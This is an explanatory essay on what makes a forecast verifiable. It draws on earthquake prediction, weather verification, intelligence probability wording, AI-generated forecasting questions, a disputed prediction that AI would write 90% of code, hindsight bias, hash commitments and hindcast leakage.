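# What makes a forecast verifiable: dates, defined terms and stated error bounds

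## What a forecast needs before anyone can judge it

A forecast is a statement about an event or quantity that no one knows yet but that people will observe later. Californians have heard all their lives that southern California is due for a big earthquake, a forecast too vague to check. In early 2004, Vladimir Keilis-Borok's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, made an earthquake forecast that people could check. It specified a magnitude of at least 6.4, an area of southern California covering about 12,000 square miles, and a final date of 5 September 2004.

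No such earthquake occurred. On 6 September anyone with an earthquake catalog could see that the Los Angeles group had been wrong, including people who thought well of its method. Nobody can ever check the claim that a region is "due for a big earthquake" in this way, because it has no minimum magnitude and no deadline. Fifty quiet years would not refute it. A magnitude 5.8 at the edge of the region would not settle it either, since some listeners would count it and others would not.

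A forecast is verifiable when people who disagree about its subject can still agree, once the time has passed, on whether it came true or how well it scored. This depends on how the forecast is worded and recorded, so it is either verifiable or not on the day it is published. Weather scientists began working on the problem in earnest in the 1880s, and seismologists in the 1970s, when many of them thought practical earthquake prediction was close. AI companies now face it too. Their safety frameworks (published policies on testing for dangerous capabilities) contain if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of ability, so someone must be able to tell whether a model has reached that level.

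### The basic terms

Weather scientists use the word "verification" for judging forecasts. Barbara Brown defines it as comparing forecasts with relevant observations in *Basic Verification Concepts*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. The word is a little misleading, because in ordinary English verifying a claim means showing that it is true. A weather forecast has been verified once it has been compared with observations, even if it turned out to be badly wrong.

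The window is the period in which the event must happen for the forecast to count as right. Lead time is the gap between when a forecast is issued and the time it covers. For example, the Centre for Humanitarian Data, a United Nations body, says a June rainfall forecast published in April has a lead time of two months. The US National Weather Service, in *Lead Time* (2020), instead measures from the forecast's reference time, which for a computer model can be some hours before publication. Under either definition, readers need the starting date to judge a correct forecast, because rain this afternoon is much easier to forecast than rain next month.

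A point forecast is a single number for a quantity, such as a maximum of 31 degrees tomorrow. A probability forecast attaches a chance to an event, such as a 70% chance of rain. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide from a World Meteorological Organization working group, separates probabilistic forecasts from deterministic ones, which carry no probability, and gives each type its own verification methods. Plain yes-or-no forecasts, such as the Los Angeles forecast, are deterministic. A threshold can turn one type of forecast into another. For example, a temperature forecast becomes a yes-or-no forecast of frost when the threshold is set at zero.

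Seismologists use the words "prediction" and "forecast" differently from weather scientists. LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* explains that a prediction specifies a magnitude, a region and a short window of hours, days or weeks, while a forecast only identifies an area where an earthquake is statistically more likely. Both are forecasts in the weather scientists' sense.

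### Verifiable, accurate, useful

Verifiability, accuracy and usefulness are separate properties of a forecast. The 2004 earthquake forecast was verifiable but wrong. JWGFVR's example, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, is verifiable and accurate but almost useless.

The same guide also gives an opposite case. A computer model predicts isolated thunderstorms at particular spots in a region, and storms do break out there, but at other spots. The model would score poorly on most standard measures, yet a forecaster writing the public bulletin would have learned from it what the public needed to hear. Brown shows a patch of forecast rain that lands beside the intended place. It was a bad forecast for the watershed's water manager, but an air traffic planner, who wants to know whether weather will block a route, might think it pretty good.

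A statement can also be useful without being verifiable. In *What Constitutes an Earthquake Prediction?* (National Academies Press), a US panel chaired by the seismologist Clarence Allen in 1976 considered statements that name a place for an earthquake but no time. The panel called them valuable, because seismic zoning maps rest on them, but did not accept them as predictions. It also saw value in very wide time windows. A forecast of an earthquake "within 25 years" is a reason to write a better building code, though not to evacuate anyone.

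Jordan (2006) later made a similar distinction in seismology. He calls a prediction scientific if it is a testable hypothesis about where and when a rupture will occur and how large it will be, usually with probabilities. He calls it useful if it gives advance warning accurate enough to justify preparing a community. A forecast can easily be testable but not nearly accurate enough to justify such preparation.

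### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

The standard treatment of what "good" means here comes from Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three kinds of goodness that forecasters and their users had been mixing up:

- Consistency is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgment.
- Quality is the match between the forecast and what people then observe.
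- Value is the benefit, economic or other, that decision makers get from using the forecast.

A forecast is consistent if it matches the forecaster's private judgment. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 40% but announces 70% to be on the safe side is being inconsistent. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) points out that no one can assess consistency directly, because the judgment exists only in the forecaster's mind, and Brooks and Doswell (1996) had nothing to report about it in their own verification work. The nearest thing to a remedy is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report honestly.

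Value and quality are loosely linked. Murphy called the relation between them inherently nonlinear, and Brown warns that a forecast can improve on some measure of quality and become less valuable to some users. Airport fog forecasts show how value, quality and consistency can conflict. Missing a fog has such serious consequences that, according to JWGFVR, forecasters may be justified in deliberately forecasting it too often. Doing so makes the forecasts more valuable but less consistent, and makes it harder to judge later how good the forecasters are. Forecasters could avoid this problem by publishing the honest probability and letting the airport choose the level at which it acts.

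Quality itself has several sides; Murphy listed nine. Accuracy is the best known, and NOAA's *Forecast Verification Glossary* defines it as the average correspondence between individual pairs of forecasts and observations. JWGFVR works through an invented year of daily rain forecasts:

| | Rain fell | No rain fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | 82 | 38 | 120 |
| No rain forecast | 23 | 222 | 245 |
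| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The forecaster was right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%, made up of 82 rainy days and 222 dry ones. The forecaster caught 78% of the rainy days (82 of 105), and 32% of the rain forecasts were false alarms (38 of 120). A person who knew nothing about the weather and forecast "no rain" every day would have been right on 260 days, or 71%.

The percentage of correct forecasts is a more misleading score when the event is rare. In 1884 Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experimental tornado forecasting program, which Murphy revisited in 1996. More than 95% of Finley's forecasts were correct, but tornadoes are so rare that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored even higher. His forecasts were verifiable, but the score was poorly chosen. Critics could find this problem only because he had forecast definite events and published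 the outcomes.

The quality of a forecast is a relation between the forecast and the observation that matches it, so it can't be measured if the wording leaves open which observation matches. Brown's rule is that forecasters must formulate forecasts so that they are verifiable. She gives an example in which even a small ambiguity about how to match the forecast to the observation changes the sign of the error. A rain gauge reads 10, and the forecast exists only at the points of a grid. The four points around the gauge have the values 0, 20, 20 and 20. The nearest point has the 0, so if the gauge is compared with that point, the forecast was 10 too low. If the gauge is compared with the average of the four points, which is 15, the same forecast was 5 too high.

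A forecast too vague to verify can still be sincere and useful. A person can honestly believe that a big earthquake is due and strap down the water heater because of it.

### The six parts

For a forecast to be verifiable, its wording and its record have to supply six things between them.

1. A defined event or quantity. Without it, the forecaster can claim any outcome of roughly the right sort.
2. A named source and judge. Without them, each side can bring its own measurement and its own referee.
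3. An issue date on record. Without it, nobody can rule out that the forecaster wrote the forecast, or sharpened it, after the event.
4. A window. Without it, the forecast can come true but can never fail.
5. A probability or error bounds. Without them, nobody can tell a near miss from a hit, or a confident forecaster from one who was guessing.
6. A rule for unclear cases. Without it, the argument over what counts begins after the event, when everyone knows which answer suits them.

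A forecast can have most of what it needs to be judged and still leave room for dispute. On 30 December 1976, six US Geological Survey scientists posted a notice outside their offices. According to TIME magazine, they predicted a magnitude 3.5 earthquake within 15 kilometers of a ranch near Hollister, California, during January 1977. On 6 January a magnitude 3.2 earthquake struck about 10 kilometers from Hollister, and the magazine called the prediction a success.

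The forecast on the wall gave the date of issue, the place and the window, but TIME's account includes no tolerance around the predicted magnitude of 3.5. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so a 3.2 shakes the ground with about half the amplitude of a 3.5, and a strict reader could call the forecast a miss. Writing "3.5, give or take 0.4" would have settled the question of size in advance. TIME also gave the distance from the town, whereas the forecast's circle was centered on the ranch. It is plausible that the forecast succeeded, but a skeptic doesn't have to accept that it did.

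A record of what was forecast matters as much as the wording. After an earthquake killed 308 people around L'Aquila, Italy, in April 2009, reports spread that Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who measured radon gas as a hobby, had predicted it. He said he had warned relatives, friends and colleagues the evening before. An international commission interviewed him and found that he had given the civil authorities no valid prediction of the main shock. His recorded warning from the previous week was that a damaging earthquake would strike Sulmona, about 55 kilometers away, within 6 to 24 hours, but none did.

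### What seismologists asked for

Seismologists arrived at much the same list. In *Responsibilities in earthquake prediction*, Allen (1976) told the Seismological Society of America that the day of public scientific predictions had suddenly arrived. He wanted each prediction to state the time, place and magnitude of the earthquake, the author's confidence, and the chance that such an earthquake would happen anyway. He also wanted predictions published in a form that makes failures as visible as successes. His panel also asked for enough precision in magnitude, area and time that people could readily judge success or failure. It wanted scientists to record and analyze their failures, and to evaluate even low-confidence predictions.

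Twenty years later Jackson (1996), in *Earthquake prediction evaluation standards applied to the VAN Method*, set out five requirements for any method that switches an earthquake alarm on or off. The two lists fit the six parts like this:

| Part | Allen | Jackson |
|---|---|---|
| Defined event or quantity | Place and magnitude | Ranges of place and magnitude |
| Named source and judge | None | None |
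| Issue date on record | Publication that gives failures equal visibility (the nearest item) | Documented evidence of all previous alarms |
| Window | Time | Range of time |
| Probability or error bounds | The author's confidence | The ranges themselves |
| Rule for unclear cases | None | None |
| Beyond the six | The chance of the earthquake happening anyway | The measurements that trigger an alarm; complete lists of predicted and of unpredicted earthquakes |

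An observer can judge a single forecast without the items in the bottom row, but cannot tell whether the result reflects the forecaster's skill. LibreTexts' *Earthquake Forecasting by Scientists* gives the example of a prediction of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or larger somewhere in the world in June, which is quite likely to come true whoever makes it. The business consultant Iben Browning made a very similar prediction a week before the Loma Prieta earthquake struck northern California in October 1989. He told a San Francisco audience to expect several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more around the world, and perhaps a volcano or two, which is about what happens in an average week. He later advertised the talk as a successful prediction of Loma Prieta, but a working group of scientists rejected the claim after finding no mention of California in the transcript.

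VAN, the method Jackson was testing, shows why a date on record is not enough. It is named after the initials of three researchers in Athens and uses electrical voltages in the ground as warning signs of earthquakes. Its proponents sent telegrams before the earthquakes they claimed as successes. But Jackson objected that the telegrams did not fully specify the predicted events, so every published statistical evaluation involved many subjective decisions after the fact. For example, some analysts allowed a distance error of 100 kilometers, while the proponents allowed 120. He concluded that VAN was not yet a testable hypothesis and so was not ready for a proper evaluation.

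Neither seismologist asked for a named source, a judge or a rule for unclear cases. They may have felt little need to, since permanent networks of seismometers record every sizable earthquake. But leaving these out still caused problems. The Athens observatory and the US Geological Survey published different magnitudes for the same Greek earthquakes, and the VAN predictions generally did not state which magnitude scale they used. Several forecasts made before the Loma Prieta earthquake had pointed to the San Andreas Fault, and scientists disagreed afterward about whether the earthquake had fulfilled them. Some placed it within the fault zone, while others held that it had broken a different fault in a different direction. In a field without comparable instruments or a catalog, the forecaster has to name the source and the judge in the forecast.

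## Defining the event: terms, source and judge

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility." A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, what odds "serious possibility" meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering that he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

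Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. No attack came in 1951, which counts in favor of the member who meant 20% and against the one who meant 80%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, then decided that neither the evidence nor the English language could support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five steps:

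| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Sherman Kent's "Words of Estimative Probability" reserves "possible" for events to which an analyst cannot attach any odds, and bans adjectives before it, which rules out "serious possibility". Its table matching phrases to odds still has gaps, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 16% has no phrase to use.

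Some people at the CIA liked the table, but Kent never got it printed in the back of every estimate. He called his opponents "poets," and one of them accused him of giving language "a bogus precision." Kent admitted that they had one strong point, which was that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. This is a good argument against a glossary, but a weaker one against putting the number in the sentence, because the reader then has no code to learn.

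Other evidence, much of it informal, also suggests that people mean different probabilities by the same word. A survey reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions. A textbook, *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021), describes seminars in which executives of large companies wrote down the range of probabilities they meant by words such as "likely." In any moderately large group, some people gave ranges for the same word that did not overlap. For example, one person might put "unlikely" at 20 to 30% and another at under 5%. By the textbook's account, the exercise was not run rigorously, but the result was very consistent.

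### The clairvoyance test

A probability expresses how likely the forecaster thinks an event is, but it doesn't define the event. Decision analysts check the definition with the clairvoyance test. They imagine a person who can see the future and answer any factual question about it, but who has no expertise or judgment. The question is well defined if the clairvoyant can answer it without asking what the questioner meant.

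The textbook applies the test to a seemingly precise question, "What will our production costs be in 2010?" The clairvoyant would need to know whether to answer in today's dollars or 2010 dollars, and whether to include depreciation, fixed costs and a share of the company's overheads. In the textbook's running example, the firm Positronics is bidding against a rival for a contract. Its staff define cost to exclude depreciation, allocated costs and truly fixed costs. They also agree to count the rival's bid only for the items the customer asked for, since a higher bid might simply reflect a bigger package.

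According to the textbook, the test is surprisingly difficult to pass. Passing it is still not enough to make a forecast verifiable, because the clairvoyant, unlike any real judge, has access to every fact. "Will this man think about his mother on 3 May?" passes the test quite well, but no judge could ever rule on it. A verifiable forecast also needs a source where the answer will appear and a judge to read it.

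### Writing the resolution criteria

Question writers set out the terms, source and judge in resolution criteria, the rules fixed in advance for deciding what happened. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company FutureSearch describe a system of AI agents they built to write forecasting questions. They published the instructions they gave it, which include a detailed modern set of these rules.

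The instructions begin with defining terms. For the question "Will Putin and Zelensky meet before 2026?", the criteria must specify whether a video call or a handshake in a corridor at someone else's summit counts as a meeting. If a term can't be defined, the instructions suggest using a proxy. For example, instead of asking whether China and Taiwan will go to war, the question writer can ask whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. "Missile" also needs a definition, but it is much easier to define than "war."

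Thresholds need the same care. One of the system's questions was whether coal would supply at least 16.00% of US net electricity generation in October 2025. "At least" means that exactly 16.00% counts as a yes, and the two decimals stop anyone from arguing that 15.7% rounds up to 16%. "Net" also matters because it excludes the electricity that power stations use themselves.

A deadline needs a time zone, because 31 December ends at different moments in Delhi and Washington. The instructions also call for a start date, so that nobody can count an event that happened before the question opened.

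The best source is a regular publication, such as a monthly government bulletin, that will report the figure whatever it turns out to be. The criteria should link to the page where the new issue will appear. The instructions warn against questions like "Will global investment in AI surpass $150 billion according to Gartner, McKinsey or similar?" Such a report might never appear. If it did, it might leave out that number and would probably come out after the deadline.

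Forecasters should also name a substitute source and say when to use it. It would have been clear which magnitude to use for the Greek earthquakes if the forecasters had specified the Athens figure, and the American one only if Athens published nothing. For large public events, such as the death of the Dalai Lama, a list of news agencies is enough because every major newspaper will report them.

Someone other than the forecaster should apply the rules. The forecast needs to identify this judge by name or role and give them the power to interpret the wording in cases nobody foresaw.

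The criteria should also state how the judge should treat an absence of news reports. Newspapers would report the Dalai Lama's death, so if none has done so by the deadline, the answer is no. But they may ignore additions to the US Treasury's sanctions list, so if the question is whether the Treasury will add at least five Venezuela-related names, the judge has to check the list itself. Annulment (cancelling the question) is for cases where the named sources fail to publish or the event has lost its meaning. The grounds for it need to be narrow and written down beforehand, or forecasters will look for flaws in questions they are about to lose in order to get them cancelled.

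### How often careful questions still fail

Bosse and colleagues also tested questions written to these rules. They gave their system 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, along with revenue forecasts for the companies in the S&P 500 share index. Its agents drafted 14,073 rough questions from this material, and other agents rewrote each one with full resolution criteria. The system kept a question only if a further set of agents graded it "great" for quality, "great" for lack of ambiguity, and "very certainly yes" on whether an AI agent could resolve it. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions were left, about one in nine of the rough questions. All of them concerned events between October and December 2025.

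In January 2026 an expert forecaster resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand, taking 13 minutes over each on average. Three needed annulment. From this the researchers estimate a rate of 3.9% for the whole set, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. (The estimate is above 3% because they started by treating every possible rate as equally likely, which amounts to adding one good and one bad question to the sample: 4 out of 102.)

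The rate at Metaculus, a leading forecasting platform where people write the questions, has been about 8%. The researchers conclude that their system does better. They may well be right, but 8% is inside their interval, and Metaculus also hosts questions that run for years, which gives sources more time to disappear. A separate group of expert forecasters judged the machine-written questions more harshly. Of the 149 they read, they accepted 112, rejected 25 as trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

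All three annulments came from missing data. A US government shutdown stopped the collection of one set of figures, and in the other two cases the permitted sources did not publish the number the question needed. This suggests that once a question's terms are clear, the most likely problem is that its source will not provide the data. However, three cases are very few, and the agents had already thrown out the questions they classified as ambiguous.

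Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged each question, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was used the 131 times they disagreed. Checked against the human expert, this panel got 4 of the 100 questions wrong, for an estimated error rate of 4.9% (interval 1.6% to 9.8%). The errors were one false yes, one false no, and two rulings on questions that should have been annulled.

The panel annulled far too few questions. An accurate judge would have annulled 3.9% of the 1,499 questions, or about 58, but the panel annulled 5, and the Gemini copies alone would have annulled none. Gemini tended to accept a snippet from a search page without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. On the sanctions question, it found no news of new names and wrongly ruled no. Another question was whether a US government web page would list any new road safety grants between two dates. Gemini saw a "last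 updated" date inside the window on the current page and ruled on that basis. Opus, with some prompts, looked up archived copies of the page from the period.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a forecast without resolution criteria. According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he expected that in three to six months the world would reach a point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code." He added that in twelve months AI "may be" writing essentially all of it.

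Unlike most remarks of its kind, this forecast has a number and a deadline. But the clairvoyant would have to ask whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean 90% of "all the code produced." In its October 2025 assessment, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety group Redwood Research charitably interpreted him as talking about Anthropic alone.

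The clairvoyant would also need to know which code to count. Programmers write a lot of code that they run once and throw away. The stricter measure counts only merged code, the lines a team has accepted into a shared codebase.

Sources also differ on what it means for AI to write a line of code. Google counts new code that AI generated and its engineers approved. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes a survey by the company Sonar that asked about code that AI had "generated or significantly assisted." The code-hosting site GitHub counts pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) that AI agents started. If a person accepts an AI's draft and rewrites half of it, the code might count under one of these measures and not another.

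For code in general, the forecast was wrong by a wide margin. Fortune (2026) put the AI-written share at about 20 to 40% in most businesses other than Anthropic. Respondents to the Sonar survey gave an average of 42% for 2025, even counting "significantly assisted" code. Anthropic's own model, Claude, gave the forecast an F when The Information asked it for a grade, but a chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence.

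The share of Anthropic's code written by AI depends on which code is counted. Redwood Research, relying partly on private conversations with employees, thought AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company and about 90% on a minority of teams. It thought the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if every useful script was included.

| Reading of "90 percent of the code" | Estimated share in late 2025 | Verdict |
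|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | About 20–40% in most businesses | False |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | About 50% | False |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Perhaps true |
| Merged lines on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | True |

Amodei judged his own forecast, shifting between these readings. In September 2025 he put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90 percent." In an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of its customers. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, and Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. An economics paper, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), cites the September remark as evidence of how much code AI writes at large software organizations, although the forecast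 would be correct at 90% but not at 70%.

He was much closer on direction than on timing. Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Google reported that AI generated 75% of its new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall. On GitHub, agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). These figures don't form a single trend because each counts something different, and no one has measured the share for the whole industry.

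Another ambiguity is whether to count code that would not exist without AI. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) suggests that by March 2026 AI might well have been generating 90% of all new lines, partly because people were using it to make apps that nobody would otherwise have written. If human programmers still write 100 lines a day and AI adds 900, AI is writing 90% of the code without having replaced any human-written lines, so whether those 900 lines count matters to someone worried about programmers' jobs.

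A version that a stranger could judge might look like this:

> AI models will write at least 90% of the lines of code that Anthropic merges into its production codebase from 1 to 30 September 2025 (UTC). A line counts as AI-written if a model produced it and no person changed it before the merge. Code that nobody would have written without AI counts, but automatically generated training data does not. The source is a figure that Anthropic publishes, with its method, by 31 December 2025 or, failing that, a count that an outside auditor with access to the same records publishes by 31 March 2026. A named judge with no stake in Anthropic decides the outcome, and annuls the forecast if neither figure is published by its deadline. The forecast probability is 65%.

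Redwood Research proposed this definition, and some gaps have been filled here. The 65% is also Redwood's guess at how much confidence Amodei's "three to six months" implied. If Redwood's estimate of 50% is about right, this forecast failed. The weak point is the source, because only Anthropic holds the records and its chief executive made the forecast. Redwood asked the company to publish the number somewhere more formal than an interview and to explain how it measured it.

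A version about all code is harder to write because no one collects the data. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) may offer the best available proxy. It used a program trained to recognize AI-written Python functions on 80 million contributions to GitHub, and estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of US developers' Python functions by December 2024. A forecaster could predict that the same program, run on code from September 2025, will give an estimate of at least 90%. This covers only open-source Python, and the program might get worse at spotting AI code as the models change. Renooij, in *Forecast Verification and the Uncertain Truth*, points out that the usual forecast scores assume the outcome can be observed with certainty, and proposes a score that allows for doubt about it. A forecaster who can't find a firm source could at least say in advance how much measurement error the judge should tolerate.

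### Precise questions and important ones

Defining the forecast this precisely has arguably made it less interesting. Amodei was answering a question about jobs. Few people outside Anthropic care what share of its merged lines of code a model wrote, and that share may be a poor measure of what they do care about. Redwood Research guessed that even at 90%, Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code of very low value.

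Later work supports the worry. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding became more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. With AI agents, the bottleneck was review, because colleagues took longer to check each change and sent more changes back.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate growth in researchers' output from growth in code. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. In Kwa's simplest model, a researcher's total output grows by a factor of *M*^β, where *M* is the growth in code and β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, output grows by √8, or about 2.8 times. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines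 to do the same job, which is Kwa's rough central guess, *M* falls to about 4.4 and output grows about 2.1 times. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Anyone with the records could verify the eightfold rise in code, but it might mean a twofold or a threefold rise in output, which is what people wanted to know, and choosing between them takes the kind of judgment that resolution criteria are supposed to remove.

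Going back to the vague question would not help, since nobody could settle that one either. A better reply is to ask several narrow questions that bracket the broad one. Take the war between China and Taiwan again. One question can be so easy to satisfy that any war would satisfy it: will the two sides' armed forces exchange fire at all? Another can be so demanding that everyone would call the result a war: will fighting between them kill more than 1,000 soldiers within 30 days? If every case of the demanding event is a war, and every war includes the easy event, then

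P(demanding event) ≤ P(war) ≤ P(easy event).

A forecaster who gives 3% and 9% for the two narrow events has therefore put the chance of war between 3% and 9% without defining "war." There was no war if no one fired, and there was one if thousands of soldiers died, but people can still argue about cases in between, such as a skirmish that kills twenty.

The same approach works for AI and programming. The easy question can be whether AI writes at least 90% of the merged lines at Anthropic, since it would if it had taken over programming there. Amodei said that programmers would still have to specify what an app does and make the overall design decisions, so a demanding question could be whether AI will take at least 90% of new products from a one-page brief to release with no human design decision or code review. Redwood Research asked for forecasts between these two, on which engineering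 tasks AI will do on its own and how much it speeds up engineers.

Bracketing takes more work, and each narrow question needs its own source and judge. It also works only if the forecaster chooses the questions before the results come in. A forecaster who chooses them afterward can nearly always find one that the forecast got right.

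## Fixing the dates: when it was said and when it falls due

Two of the six parts of a verifiable forecast concern time: the recorded issue date and the window, whose last day is the due date.

### Why memory is a poor record

In February 1972, just before President Nixon flew to China, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of each of fifteen possible results of the trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. They did the same for his visit to Moscow that May. After each trip, they gave the students the same list again without warning and asked them to repeat their original probabilities, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. Then they asked which of the events had happened (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974).

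For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. Students who had given an event a 10% chance typically remembered giving it about 58% if they believed it had happened, and about 13% if they believed it had not. Both figures come from lines that the psychologists fitted to the typical answers. Ordinary forgetting would make both memories less accurate, but it would not create such a large difference between them.

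The evidence is weaker for events that the students thought had not happened. Only 57% of the students tended to remember giving these events lower probabilities than they had, which could be chance. Only about half of the original students were in class for the second round, though some of the others replied by mail.

The original forecasts were fairly good, except that unlikely events happened more often than predicted. For example, students believed that 16% of the events they had given a 5% chance had come true. These surprises nearly vanished in the forecasts as students remembered them. Forecasters who grade themselves from memory will therefore think they understood events better than they did, and have little reason to change their methods.

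Those students were trying to be accurate, but a forecaster with a reputation to protect can also edit the forecast afterward, or write "the market will rise" in one notebook and "the market will fall" in another. Both notebooks have genuine dates, but the forecaster shows people only the one that turned out right.

### Dated pages, registries and hashes

There are several ways to put a forecast on record, and they prove different things.

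| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated publication that others hold copies of | The forecast existed by that date in those words | Whether the forecaster published a different forecast elsewhere |
| Public version history | What the text was at each moment and when it changed | Whether the owner of the site can rewrite the history |
| Registry run by someone else, with no deletions | Every forecast the person entered, including the failures | Forecasts the person never entered |
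| Published cryptographic hash | A secret text existed by that date in those words | How many other secret texts there are |

A forecaster's own website is the weakest of these records, since its owner can change both the text and the date. A copy in a library or web archive solves this problem. Registries are the best protection against selective reporting, if people know which forecasts belong in them. Medical researchers similarly register what a drug trial will measure before they enroll patients, so that they can't later pick whichever measure came out well.

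A hash is useful when the forecast has to stay secret for a while, perhaps because it would move a market. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters, called a hash. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a string of 64 characters beginning d7a8fbb3. With a period added at the end of the sentence, the string begins ef537f25. Nobody is known to have found two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, or a practical way to work back from a hash to an unknown text.

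Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 35% chance that a company will miss a loan payment due on 30 June 2027.

1. On 1 March she writes down the forecast in full and adds twelve random characters, such as v8Rk2mQx71Tz.
2. She computes the hash of the whole line and publishes it somewhere with a date she can't alter, such as a newspaper.
3. After 30 June she publishes the line itself. Anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the newspaper. If she had changed 35% to 65%, the two would not match.

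The random characters stop people from working out the forecast from its hash. Without them, a rival who guessed the wording could hash a version for each of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

The analyst could still cheat by publishing 101 hashes in 101 places, one for each percentage from 0 to 100, and later revealing only the forecast that turned out best. To rule this out, she can record her hashes in a numbered registry and promise to reveal every one by a stated date.

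### Tests on events that have already happened

A forecaster with no record can try to build one quickly by running a new method on old events. Weather scientists need these results, called hindcasts, because seasonal forecasters in most countries started only in the 1990s or later and rarely issue more than one forecast a month. But Mason (2011), in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, warns that hindcasts are often difficult to produce without adding "artificial skill," which makes the method look better than it will be on new seasons.

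In an example Mason gives from Kalbarri, Western Australia, a climate model's "forecasts" of January to March rainfall from 1971 to 2000 had a correlation of 0.39 with the rain that fell. Without the three wettest years, the correlation drops to 0.08. The model dates from 1996, so its builders could have known the rainfall for most of those years. Even if they never looked at it, someone choosing between several models could easily pick the one that happened to get the three wettest years right.

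The problem is worse for AI forecasters, because later information can leak into the test in more ways. A language model may have read about the outcome during training. If it can search the web, it may find an article from after the event, or an old page that someone has since updated. The choice of questions can also hint at the answer, because a person who writes questions about last year already knows which obscure disputes became important.

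Bosse and colleagues closed off most of these routes by using machine-written questions about the last months of 2025, written before the outcomes occurred. Their AI agents then searched the live web between 21 and 27 October 2025, and the researchers saved the agents' notes. Models forecast from these notes, and the researchers could test newer models on them later. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out too late to do its own research in October, so it used notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 had gathered. It scored 0.134 against GPT-5's 0.149 on the Brier score, a measure of error where lower is better.

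The saved notes do not control for what a model learned in training. The researchers told each model that it was still October, but an instruction can't remove what the model learned about November. The comparison is therefore fair only if Gemini's training data ended before the events in the questions. The agents might also have found answers online for questions that resolved in the first few days of the test, because questions could fall due from 15 October.

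A test on past events is still worth running, because a method that fails on old data, where it has every advantage, will probably fail on new data too. Success is much weaker evidence, because nobody can be sure that the method had no access to information from after the forecast date.

### Windows that can close

Words such as "soon" and "eventually" set no last day, so over the years a forecaster who uses them collects successes and no failures.

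Fixing a deadline solves this, but the length of the window determines how much a success is worth. Jackson, in *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, wrote out a sample prediction of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in a region that includes all of California, between the first moment of 1996 and the first moment of 1997, Greenwich time. Such earthquakes happen there about 1.5 times a year. If they come at random at a rate *r*, the chance of at least one in a time *t* is

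1 − e^(−*rt*).

With *r* = 1.5 a year, a person who knows nothing about earthquakes has these chances of being right:

| Window | Chance of a hit by luck |
|---|---|
| One week | 3% |
| One month | 12% |
| One year | 78% |
| Three years | 99% |

A hit in a named week would be impressive, while a hit in a named three-year period would show almost nothing.

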